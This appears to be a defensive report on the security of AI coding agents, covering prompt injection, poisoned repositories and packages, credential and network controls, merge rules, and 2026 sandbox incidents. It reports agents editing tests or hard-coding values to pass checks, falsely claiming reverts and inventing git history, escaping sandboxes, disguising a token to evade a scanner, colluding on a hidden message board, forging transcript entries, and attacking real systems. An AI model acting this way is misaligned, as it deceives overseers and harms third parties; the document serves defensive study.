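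The attack needs an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out, so removing any one of the three prevents it. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually has all three by default: the developer's files, documentation and packages written by strangers, and a shell that can connect to the internet. An agent can also send data out by posting it publicly. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that researchers used only a politely worded issue to get GitHub's own agent to read a private repository and post its contents in public.

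Willison doesn't think a second AI model that looks for attacks is a solution, because it will miss some. He recommends running agents in a sandbox, preferably on somebody else's computer. He also enjoys running agents with few restrictions, and says that much of his own code is open source, so there is less private data to steal. A company with customer records in its test database would risk more by working this way.

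The trifecta explains theft better than accidental leaks. The screenshot leaks involved private data and a way to send it out, but no untrusted content, so a defence that only looks for hostile instructions would have found nothing to block. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents and ran five current models on them. All five caused more harm in the incidents without an attacker than in those with prompt injection. That comparison covers every kind of harm, including deletions, so it doesn't show that accidental leaks are more common than data theft.

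### Poisoned repositories

An attacker can also plant code and wait for the agent to run it. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) tested how much the user's request affects this risk. The researchers took 20 real open-source projects, added code that tried to send a planted secret to an outside server, and then gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, everyday tasks in them. An attack counted as successful if a mock server inside the test environment received the secret.

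The team varied the task, the wording of the request and the extra instructions supplied to the agent, for 1,920 runs in total. The task mattered most:

| What the user asked for | Runs in which the secret got out |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Running the tests executes whatever code the attacker has put in them, even though it sounds like the safest of the four requests because it asks for no change to the code. In a separate breakdown, the agents raised an alarm in 30.9% of installation runs but only 8.2% of test runs, although they opened the poisoned file in most runs of both kinds. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent setting up a project inspects its configuration, whereas an agent asked to run tests treats the files as tools to use.

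The paper's figures imply that the secret also leaked in roughly a quarter of the test runs in which the agent never opened the file containing the planted code. In those runs the model had no planted text to obey or resist, and a person running the same test command would have leaked the same secret, so the experiment is only partly a study of prompt injection.

Very short, vague requests led to slightly fewer leaks than ordinary ones (19.4% compared with 24.2%). The paper gives two conflicting explanations: the agent explores more and discovers the attack, or it does less work and never reaches the planted code. A detailed example supports the second, with the agent making 37 tool calls after the short request and 52 after the ordinary one. Vague requests are a weak defence if they reduce leaks by causing the agent to skip tests.

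Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more alarms but didn't clearly reduce leaks, often because the alarm came after the code had run. The pattern across tasks was the same with the model GPT-5.5 and with the agents OpenCode and Claude Code, although Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 leaked the least. These models are from early 2026, and newer ones may leak less often. The agents had permission to run everything, so the experiment didn't test whether a person approving each command would have stopped the attacks.

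### Packages that run code when installed

A malicious package can affect a project even if the project's own code is sound. Packages can run their own scripts during installation or a build, so an attacker who takes over a popular package gains the access of whoever started the installation. When an agent installs the package on a laptop, that is usually the developer's access.

Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) describes malware spread through npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. The malware looked for AI agents on the victim's machine and prompted them to search for secrets, which helped it steal credentials. Okta calls it one of the first attacks to use agents this way. The agents were useful because they were already installed and could interpret unfamiliar files. A developer could therefore be exposed through an idle agent.

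Coding agents can themselves bring in malicious packages. According to Northdoor's *When AI tools become attack vectors*, anyone who updated Claude Code through npm in a window of about three hours on 31 March 2026 may have received a compromised version of Axios, a widely used package for web requests. It contained a program that gives an attacker remote access to the machine, but a pull request would show at most a changed version number. Northdoor advises replacing every secret on any workstation updated in that window.

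### Keeping real credentials away from the agent

The most direct defence is to keep secrets and sensitive data out of the agent's environment. NVIDIA's AI Red Team spent six months assessing agents and repeatedly found, among other failures, secrets exposed in plain text and no limits on outbound network access. It recommends storing secrets in a dedicated secrets manager that the agent can't read.

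The agent still has to use some services, and a credential broker lets it do so without holding the keys. The broker is a separate program outside the sandbox that stores the real key. When the agent needs to call the payment company, it sends the request without the key. The broker checks where the request is going, adds the key and forwards it. The agent gets the reply, but the key never enters its context, environment or transcript. According to Docker, its sandboxes are one commercial attempt to keep credentials out of the agent's reach. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* still lists brokered credentials as an open research problem.

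If the secret in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had been a credential, a broker would have protected it from the planted code, because there would have been nothing to find. It wouldn't have helped with the screenshots, which contained data rather than keys. A broker also doesn't stop an agent from making bad requests, so an agent that can ask it to delete a disk can still delete the disk without seeing the password.

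Hiding credentials from the agent also breaks some normal work. A program may need the key on the laptop to start or to sign a message. Many databases don't use ordinary web requests, so a broker built for the web doesn't work with them. Debugging gets harder too. If a login fails because somebody pasted a space at the end of the password, an agent that can't see the password will probably look for the fault elsewhere.

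An easier option is to give the agent fake or test-only keys, which are enough for most of the shop's checkout work. Filtering is less dependable. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes a filter that recognises credentials in the environment by their name or form. It misses secrets that look like ordinary values, doesn't cover files, and leaves GitHub tokens in place, presumably because agents need them to push code.

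### Short-lived tokens for one task

If the agent must hold a credential, the team can limit what a thief would gain from it. A token for the checkout task might allow the agent only to read one repository and push to one branch. It might also expire after an hour, so someone who finds it in a transcript the next day can't use it. The token at PocketOS wasn't limited to the agent's task.

Limiting the scope of the agents' credentials would probably have prevented many of the screenshot leaks. The agents could create public repositories because they were using the developer's full GitHub login. They couldn't have done so with a token that only worked on the company's private repository. Somebody would then have had to attach the screenshots in a browser, or the company would have had to give agents a private place to put images, which would have added a little work.

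The time limit is much less useful against automated theft. Malicious code can send a token away and use it within seconds, and an hour is long enough to copy a small company's customer database.

Short token lifetimes also interrupt long jobs. If an agent works for several hours and its token expires while it is uploading results, something has to issue another. If the agent can renew the token without limit, anyone controlling the agent can too. Narrow scopes also interrupt work, because people often can't predict what a task will need. An agent fixing a checkout bug may find the fault in a shared library in another repository, and then it has to stop and ask for access.

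Many services don't make such tokens easy to use. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside services. Of these, 88% needed a credential and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets an app act for a user without the user's password.

### Limiting outbound network access

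An allowlist lists the only addresses that the agent's environment may contact. Willison explains that Claude Code's sandbox enforces one by sending web traffic through a proxy that checks each destination. Connections to any other address fail. This removes outside communication from his trifecta, so a successful injection has nowhere to send the data. It also works against malicious code that the model never read, if that code runs inside the same sandbox.

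Willison calls controlling files easy and controlling the network "really hard". This is partly because the addresses an agent needs can carry data in both directions. An agent that contributes to a project on GitHub needs to reach GitHub, which is where the screenshots went, so an allowlist that permits the whole site would have let them all through. The proxy would have to distinguish pushing to the company's repository from creating a public one, or the agent's token would have to forbid creating public repositories. The agent also has to reach the model provider, so an allowlist doesn't change what Roleke recorded.

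Installing dependencies is the task most likely to break. Adding the npm registry to the allowlist isn't always enough, because some packages download files from other sites during installation. After each failure, the developer is tempted to add another address or turn the limit off. An agent without general web access also can't look up an unfamiliar error or read the documentation for a new service.

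One way around this is to install the packages in a separate job that has internet access but no credentials, then start the agent in the finished environment with the network closed. A malicious installation script finds nothing to steal, and anything it leaves behind can't send data out later. The arrangement suits projects whose dependencies rarely change, because somebody has to approve a new package and rebuild the environment whenever the agent needs one halfway through a task.

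A team can also install only from its own package server and hold back new versions for a few days. That delay would have kept out the compromised Axios release, which was available for about three hours. The server then needs protecting too, since a package service at OpenAI was compromised in 2026. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so the team needs a way to let those through sooner.

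## Can an agent change or skip the checks themselves?

An agent can weaken the tests or review meant to catch mistakes, even through changes that appear in a pull request. It might edit a test until it passes, change a file that runs automatically, or use a developer's account to approve and merge its own work. Merge rules can stop most of this, but they apply only at the merge, and some files that run automatically do so earlier.

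### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

Suppose the shop's test checks for $2.10 of tax on a certain basket and the agent's new code returns $2.00. CI will pass whether the agent fixes the code or changes the expected figure to $2.00. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several edits that let CI pass without a fix, including skipping the test, changing its sample data and rewriting its assertions (the lines that compare a result with the expected one). Zhong and colleagues cite three reports of agents that changed assertions instead of fixing the code.

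A reviewer can see such an edit in the diff but may not know which figure is right. Banning test edits isn't practical, because somebody has to update the figure if the tax rate really has changed. A team can instead have CI also run the main branch's version of the tests. Any test that passes only in its new version deserves a closer look.

An agent can also leave the test alone and write code just to pass it. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured this with small programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass was cheating. Some tasks had one wrong expected value, and others had tests that contradicted each other.

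| Model | Impossible tasks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 | 1.7% |

The agents had permission to edit the tests, but no cheating run ended with an edited test. Each time, the agent had changed the code to match the wrong value in the test, for example by adding a line that returned that value for that one input. Changing the code this way can't satisfy two contradictory tests, and no agent passed a task that had them. On the tasks with a single wrong value, Sonnet cheated 43% of the time.

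Of the 55 cheats that Ghosh collected, 16 were in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any test, so they weren't a response to repeated test failures. Some of the 55 came from runs with a warning that an AI reviewer would read the transcript.

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where most tests are possible to pass. But real projects do contain outdated tests, and an agent that meets one may do the same thing. Larger jobs also give agents more opportunity to do this. *SpecBench* (2026) had agents build software from a specification and compared their results on visible and hidden tests. The gap grew with the complexity of the task. Some agents built features that worked separately but not together, and some stored the visible tests' answers in a lookup table.

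Agents sometimes remove a check from the program itself. In one case from Al Hasan and Biswas, an agent had to fix errors about mismatched data types. It commented out the code that validated the data and left "TODO" notes in its place.

### Files that run before review

Some project files run without anyone deliberately starting them. The table is based on Docker's list of these files and covers the case where an agent has changed one on a developer's laptop.

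| File | When it runs | Does the diff show the change? | Can a merge rule stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git hooks in `.git` | At a commit, a push or another Git action | No | No. Hooks in `.git` never reach the pull request. |
| Build scripts | At the next build or installation | Yes, if Git tracks the file | Only for colleagues who wait for the merge |
| Editor settings | When someone opens the project in the editor | Yes, if Git tracks the file | Only for colleagues who wait for the merge |
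| CI settings | Usually at the push | Yes | Only for later runs on the main branch |

Docker can put an agent's work on a separate branch, but warns that this is a convenience and not a security boundary. The agent still has access to the whole repository, including the hooks.

Many teams also use hooks as a check, for instance to scan for passwords before each commit. An agent that can write to `.git` can change such a hook, and Git has an option to skip some hooks. The hook is still useful for catching honest mistakes early, but the team should repeat the check in CI.

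CI settings need the most care because they define the check. GitHub normally runs CI on a pull request using the settings in that pull request. If an agent removes the test command from those settings, the job runs no tests but may still report success, which satisfies a merge rule that requires the job to pass. The new settings may also give the proposed code access to any credentials CI provides on that branch, before a reviewer has opened the diff.

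CI can change without any edit to the repository. Its settings often call steps written by other people and refer to them by a version label, which the owner can move to different code. In October 2026, GitHub made lockfiles for these steps generally available (GitHub, 2026). A lockfile records the exact commit of each outside step, and of any further steps it calls, so CI keeps running the same code even if a label moves. Administrators can require a lockfile, and updates to the outside steps then appear as edits to a tracked file, which a reviewer can question.

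### Merge rules for agents

A protected main branch keeps out an agent's unreviewed commits if the rules also apply to administrators and the agent can't change them. An agent session at Bashi AI was able to switch off the required approvals, which an account without administrator rights could not have done.

The shop could protect its most important files by requiring a named developer's approval for changes to payment and tax tests, build scripts, CI settings and the list of owners itself. GitHub reads this list from the branch that will receive the change, so a pull request can't remove the owner whose approval it needs. The list should cover few files, because a person who has to approve changes to half the project will probably start approving without reading.

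Neither rule prevents code from running in CI before review. GitHub can hold CI for pull requests from outside contributors until a maintainer approves the run, but this doesn't apply to an agent that pushes to the team's own repository through a developer's account. The team could give the agent an outside account and have it propose changes from its own copy of the repository. A maintainer would then have to check the CI settings and scripts before approving each run. A less disruptive option is to let CI start immediately without valuable credentials, and to keep those for deployment jobs that a person has to approve.

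The agent and the reviewer also need separate identities. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but it can only compare accounts. If one developer's agent opens a pull request and another developer's agent approves it, each under its user's name, GitHub records a normal review by a colleague, as it did when agents used the lead's account at Bashi AI. An agent with its own account can push branches and open pull requests but can't pass as a person unless its environment also contains the developer's login.

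A separate account creates a smaller problem, because the developer who gave the agent its task can now approve the result, and GitHub counts this as an independent review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for pull requests by people was 21.5%. That developer has at least read code they didn't write, but they may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task, especially if their own instructions caused it. For changes to payments or logins, a second approver is worth the delay. Someone who works alone has to rely more on tests.

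### When the agent's report is false

In September 2025, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service on Cloudflare, a hosting platform, and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." According to the developer's report, which Al Hasan and Biswas use as their main example, the agent edited a configuration file anyway and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent claimed to have reverted the file and said `git diff` showed no changes, but the changes were still there. The agent also declared the work complete and pushed code that the developer hadn't verified. It had added a package without checking that it would work on Cloudflare, and the package crashed production. The developer had to do an emergency rollback.

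The developer could have checked the claim about the file in a few seconds. A plain `git diff` leaves out staged and committed changes, so it can be empty even when the file differs from the original, though nobody has established whether that happened here. Comparing the file with the last commit from before the agent started is safer, and is roughly what a pull request does.

In another case, a user told an agent to keep the existing design of a program's data collection code. The agent rewrote the code, and the program crashed. The agent then explained the crash with an invented history of Git commits that shifted the blame away from its own changes. These commits apparently existed only in the agent's reply, so running `git log` would have shown that they weren't real.

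Both cases date from 2025 and rest on the users' accounts. Newer models may make fewer false claims, but they can still leave out something important. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 cheated 52 times and never mentioned it during the task, mostly because they wrote no visible text. Ghosh then asked the models for a final report on what they had changed and anything the user should know. The models disclosed the special case in all 55 reports, including those from Haiku.

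Asking for such a report takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't replace a check, since the agent in the Cloudflare case gave a false answer to a direct complaint. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend requiring evidence from tools for any action an agent claims to have taken. For a reviewer, that evidence is mostly the diff, which GitHub computes from the actual commits, and test results from a CI server that the agent doesn't control.

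Rerunning the tests independently exposes invented results, but not code written to fit those tests. Ghosh dealt with this by copying the files out after the agent had stopped and running tests it had never seen. A company could keep a few hidden tests for its most important calculations. They stay useful only while agents can't read them, so they can't be in the same repository as the code. Somebody also has to update them when the requirements change.

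Automated review is a partial alternative. Ghosh's fixed rules, which looked for signs such as edited tests and expected values copied into the code, caught 27 of the 55 cheats. An AI reviewer caught all 55, even when it read only the final report, but the reports admitted the cheating, which made it easier to catch.

The agent's description still matters because it affects how people review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research that links agents' descriptions to how much reviewers engage and whether they merge the change. Reviewers seem to notice some bad descriptions. Gong and others found that pull requests whose descriptions don't match the code take longer to merge and are less likely to be accepted (cited in Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 2026).

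### How closely do people review agents' work?

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). They also compared agents with people in a smaller group of projects that had pull requests from both.

| | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
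| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| A person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the full sample, 84% of agents' pull requests show no sign of a human reviewer. But in projects where both agents and people submitted code, people took part about equally often whether an agent or a person had written it. Much of the shortage of recorded reviews therefore seems to come from agents working in projects that rarely record reviews for anyone.

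The content of people's comments differed more. In the shared projects, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. The study doesn't measure how carefully people read changes. Apart from those commands, it counted almost every comment as human review, including a bare "looks good to me", and it counted no review when a maintainer merged a change without commenting, even though the maintainer may have read it carefully.

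Agarwal and colleagues followed merged pull requests over time and found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the same as for people. Agents' pull requests still merged several times faster and drew less discussion, even allowing for the number of lines changed.

The trend isn't settled. Agarwal and colleagues cite another study in which individual reviewers became less careful with agents' work over time, approving more and commenting less. Their own comparison also depends on how they classify the developer who invoked the agent. Agents' work gets independent review more often than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author.

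These figures don't show how many faults reviewers found. They also come from public projects, and a company with strict merge rules may have very different results. Still, they show that a team shouldn't assume somebody has read a change just because it went through a pull request. The team can require an approval from a person's account and occasionally check that the person actually gave it.

### Agents that run inside CI

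GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, rather than on a developer's laptop. The agents do jobs such as sorting bug reports and investigating failed tests. A maintainer describes the job in plain English, and the software turns that description into ordinary CI settings. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub released the tool to all repositories on github.com on 28 October 2026.

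An agent in CI can be more exposed than one on a laptop. CI jobs often hold tokens for publishing packages or deploying the site, and on a public repository anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) for the agent to read. GitHub's March 2026 design description, *Under the hood*, explains that everything in a GitHub Actions job has the same trust level by default. An agent that followed instructions in a stranger's issue could therefore read the job's tokens and send them anywhere.

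GitHub designed the system on the assumption that the agent will try to read, change and send things it shouldn't. Suppose the online shop uses it to answer new issues. The process runs roughly like this:

1. A first job checks that the event is allowed to start the workflow and cleans up the incoming text.
2. The agent starts in an isolated container with read-only access to the repository. It has no secrets. A separate proxy holds the key for the model provider, and a gateway holds the credentials for connectors.
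3. A firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can contact.
4. The agent writes its answer as a request to post a comment. The system holds the request until the agent has stopped.
5. Fixed checks reject any type of action that the workflow's author hasn't allowed. They also limit the number of actions, for example to three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses.
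6. A detection job, which has no permissions of its own, uses AI to look for malicious output.
7. Another job, with permission to write to issues and little else, posts the comment.

The separation between the agent and the final job is the most useful part. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes it as a way to limit what a successful prompt injection can do, because the agent can't write to GitHub directly. The system also keeps logs at the firewall, proxy and gateway, so an investigator doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

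An agent needs compilers and other programs to work on code, and installing them all in its container would mean opening the firewall to more addresses. As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the CI machine's files and hides selected folders behind empty ones. This protects sensitive files only if the hidden folders include all of them.

GitHub says that write operations need explicit approval, but unlike in code review, the workflow's author gives it in advance by listing the permitted types of action. If the agent proposes a code change, it becomes a pull request, which can wait for tests and reviewers. Nobody has to read a comment before it appears, however, and on a public issue it is visible to everyone as soon as the last job posts it.

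The GitLost leak, which began with a politely worded issue, happened in this system. Noma Security, which found the weakness, reports in *GitLost* (2026) that the workflow could read private repositories and comment in a public one. Untrusted issue text could therefore lead the agent to publish private content without anyone stealing a token. Keeping secrets away from the agent doesn't help when the sensitive material is ordinary text it has permission to read, and a filter that looks for passwords wouldn't remove a page of private documentation. GitHub had already said in March that it planned controls that would take into account whether a repository was public or private.

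The protections also depend on how a team sets up each workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they don't cover write permissions granted directly or custom jobs that a team adds. A developer who finds the restrictions inconvenient could give the agent write access, which would let it make changes itself instead of only proposing them.

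For the shop, the simplest precaution is to give any workflow that reads strangers' issues access to the public repository only. The workflow's permissions are set in a tracked file, so that file should be on the list of files that need a named owner's approval. Otherwise an agent could propose wider access for itself in a pull request about something else.

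## What do the sandbox failures of 2026 show?

GitHub isolates the agents in its CI system because it assumes they may try to do something they shouldn't. AI companies isolate the agents they test for the same reason. In 2026, agents in several test environments still reached real systems, and some agents broke into them.

The sandbox failures of 2026 fall into three kinds, and the remedy depends on the kind. In an escape, the agent uses a flaw to get past a working boundary. In a misconfiguration, someone has left the boundary open by mistake. With permitted access, the agent is allowed to use the internet and does something there that nobody intended.

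| Case | Boundary | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed 20 July | Escape | OpenAI was monitoring a limited internal trial. |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Escape | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. |
| Four incidents at Anthropic, disclosed 30 July and 9 September | Misconfiguration | Anthropic searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. |
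| UK AI Security Institute, July | Permitted access | A security alert reported unusual outgoing data. |
| Real websites, disclosed by Anthropic on 9 October | Permitted access, with limits that the agent got around | Anthropic observed it in tests and internal use. |

### A pull request from inside a sandbox

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the case closest to everyday coding. OpenAI was testing an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions instead and opened a pull request on GitHub.

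Where earlier models had given up, the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox. It found one and opened a public pull request, which the sandbox should have blocked.

The task did not call for an attack. The model had two conflicting instructions, which can happen to any agent when a project's README includes a step the user has ruled out.

Opening a pull request normally starts review, but on a public project it also publishes the contents. In this case, OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by an agent running Claude Opus 4.7.

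On another problem, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token, so the model disguised the token and carried on. The model wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long session can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

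OpenAI paused internal access to the model and restored limited access several weeks before publishing this account. During the pause, it turned the failures into tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it rated the ones they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran, so the low rating reflects the outcome more than the risk.

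### Out through the package service

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running them without its products' safeguards on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the sandboxes had no direct internet connection. The agents could install software through an internal package service called Artifactory, and many of them shared a login for it.

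A company that runs its own package server has a similar arrangement. At OpenAI, the service let agents communicate between sandboxes and, through previously unknown flaws, reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training can't open the files linked in a spreadsheet task. It tries to get online through the package service, fails and leaves a file behind. |
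| 12 May | Another agent leaves a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents find such notes and add their own, which creates a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the service. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by the agents makes the service crash. OpenAI rebuilds it, revokes the agents' credentials and resumes its cyber tests. |
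| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board on the rebuilt service. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them on the board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face. It tells the public the next day. |

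The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that serve its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

On 13 July, the agents also changed a private Hugging Face repository and opened a draft pull request. Nobody merged it, but opening it started the repository's CI, which ran the agents' code and contacted an outside machine. Merge rules couldn't have prevented this because the CI didn't need a merge to run. They can't stop a changed CI file from running at the push for the same reason.

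### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had at least two chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found some cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

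Even after the July crash, the incident response leaders didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) points out that the cyber tests resumed before OpenAI had connected the warning signs.

Hugging Face missed a signal too. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), its security system correctly linked the first signs together as an attack but didn't rate the alert serious enough to page the on-call team. The company still found the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realized it was involved. OpenAI finally discovered this through an alert on 19 July about agents attacking its own systems.

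OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the responders did receive an alert in June and let the run continue.

### What METR found

The best outside account of the scale is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

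Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part in the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% quickly joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined to help the others. Some agents refused, and *Deviant Machines* quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical".

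METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, although OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret text that counts as proof of success. They didn't submit it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an improperly obtained answer. OpenAI's setup had no such check, so much of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to defeat a safeguard that didn't exist. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which separately recreated steps of the incident, found a similarly intense interest in the scoring.

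Impossible tasks contributed a great deal. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to end up on the board.

About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries, which showed a different command from the one the agent ran. All the examples METR noticed were small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, and METR hadn't read OpenAI's report before publishing its own. If METR is right, a transcript is reliable evidence of uncovered actions only when a system the agent can't access records it.

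METR's review had its own limits. It covered almost nothing before 7 July, AI read most of the transcripts, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

### Did training encourage this?

Training may be part of the explanation. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that agents had sometimes earned a reward for getting around an obstacle. One agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site had no setting for this, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the internal research model that drove most of the attack.

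Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where agents could cheat. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models didn't go as far. Another AI model simulated the result of every action, so the experiment shows what the trained model would try but not whether it could escape a real sandbox.

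OpenAI also believes that training agents to work together through an official tool led them to improvise their own communication channels. Posting a question on a shared service is fairly harmless in itself, and a developer missing a file might do the same. It became dangerous at OpenAI because other agents replied with credentials and ways to get through the boundary.

### A network left open by mistake

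OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own tests for similar cases. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

In all four, Claude was trying to capture a "flag", a piece of secret data on a fictional company's machine. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

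| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its production data | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
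| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually realised that the target was real and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet analysed this run in depth, but the model had tried and failed to end its task |

No agent had to break out of a sandbox. Anthropic writes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Both companies could have found the mistake earlier by checking the network before the tests or watching the logs during them. Anthropic could initially reach two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

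In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, since Claude had been working from false information. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 session from several points and edited the text to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but continued until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to two faults: the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task, and it is willing to cause harm to finish. The internal model continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

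Anthropic's two diagnoses are compatible. The open network made the harm possible, and the false instruction gave the model a reason to dismiss what it saw. A development team can easily make both mistakes by telling an agent it is working in staging while production credentials are on the same machine. The agent at PocketOS, which nobody had asked to attack anything, wrongly assumed that a disk belonged to staging.

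### When the testers had allowed internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July in which AISI deliberately gave agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

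In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It opened a pull request and used accounts under several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

Code review worked here, but it protected only the project's code. The agent also sent messages and files directly to people to get them or their coding tools to run malicious code. It left public notes for other agents, which later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warns that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people staying alert.

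The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when a general security system flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

Some of the test's instructions were wrong and led agents to believe they couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI hadn't thought this necessary. But the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, since it also appeared in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

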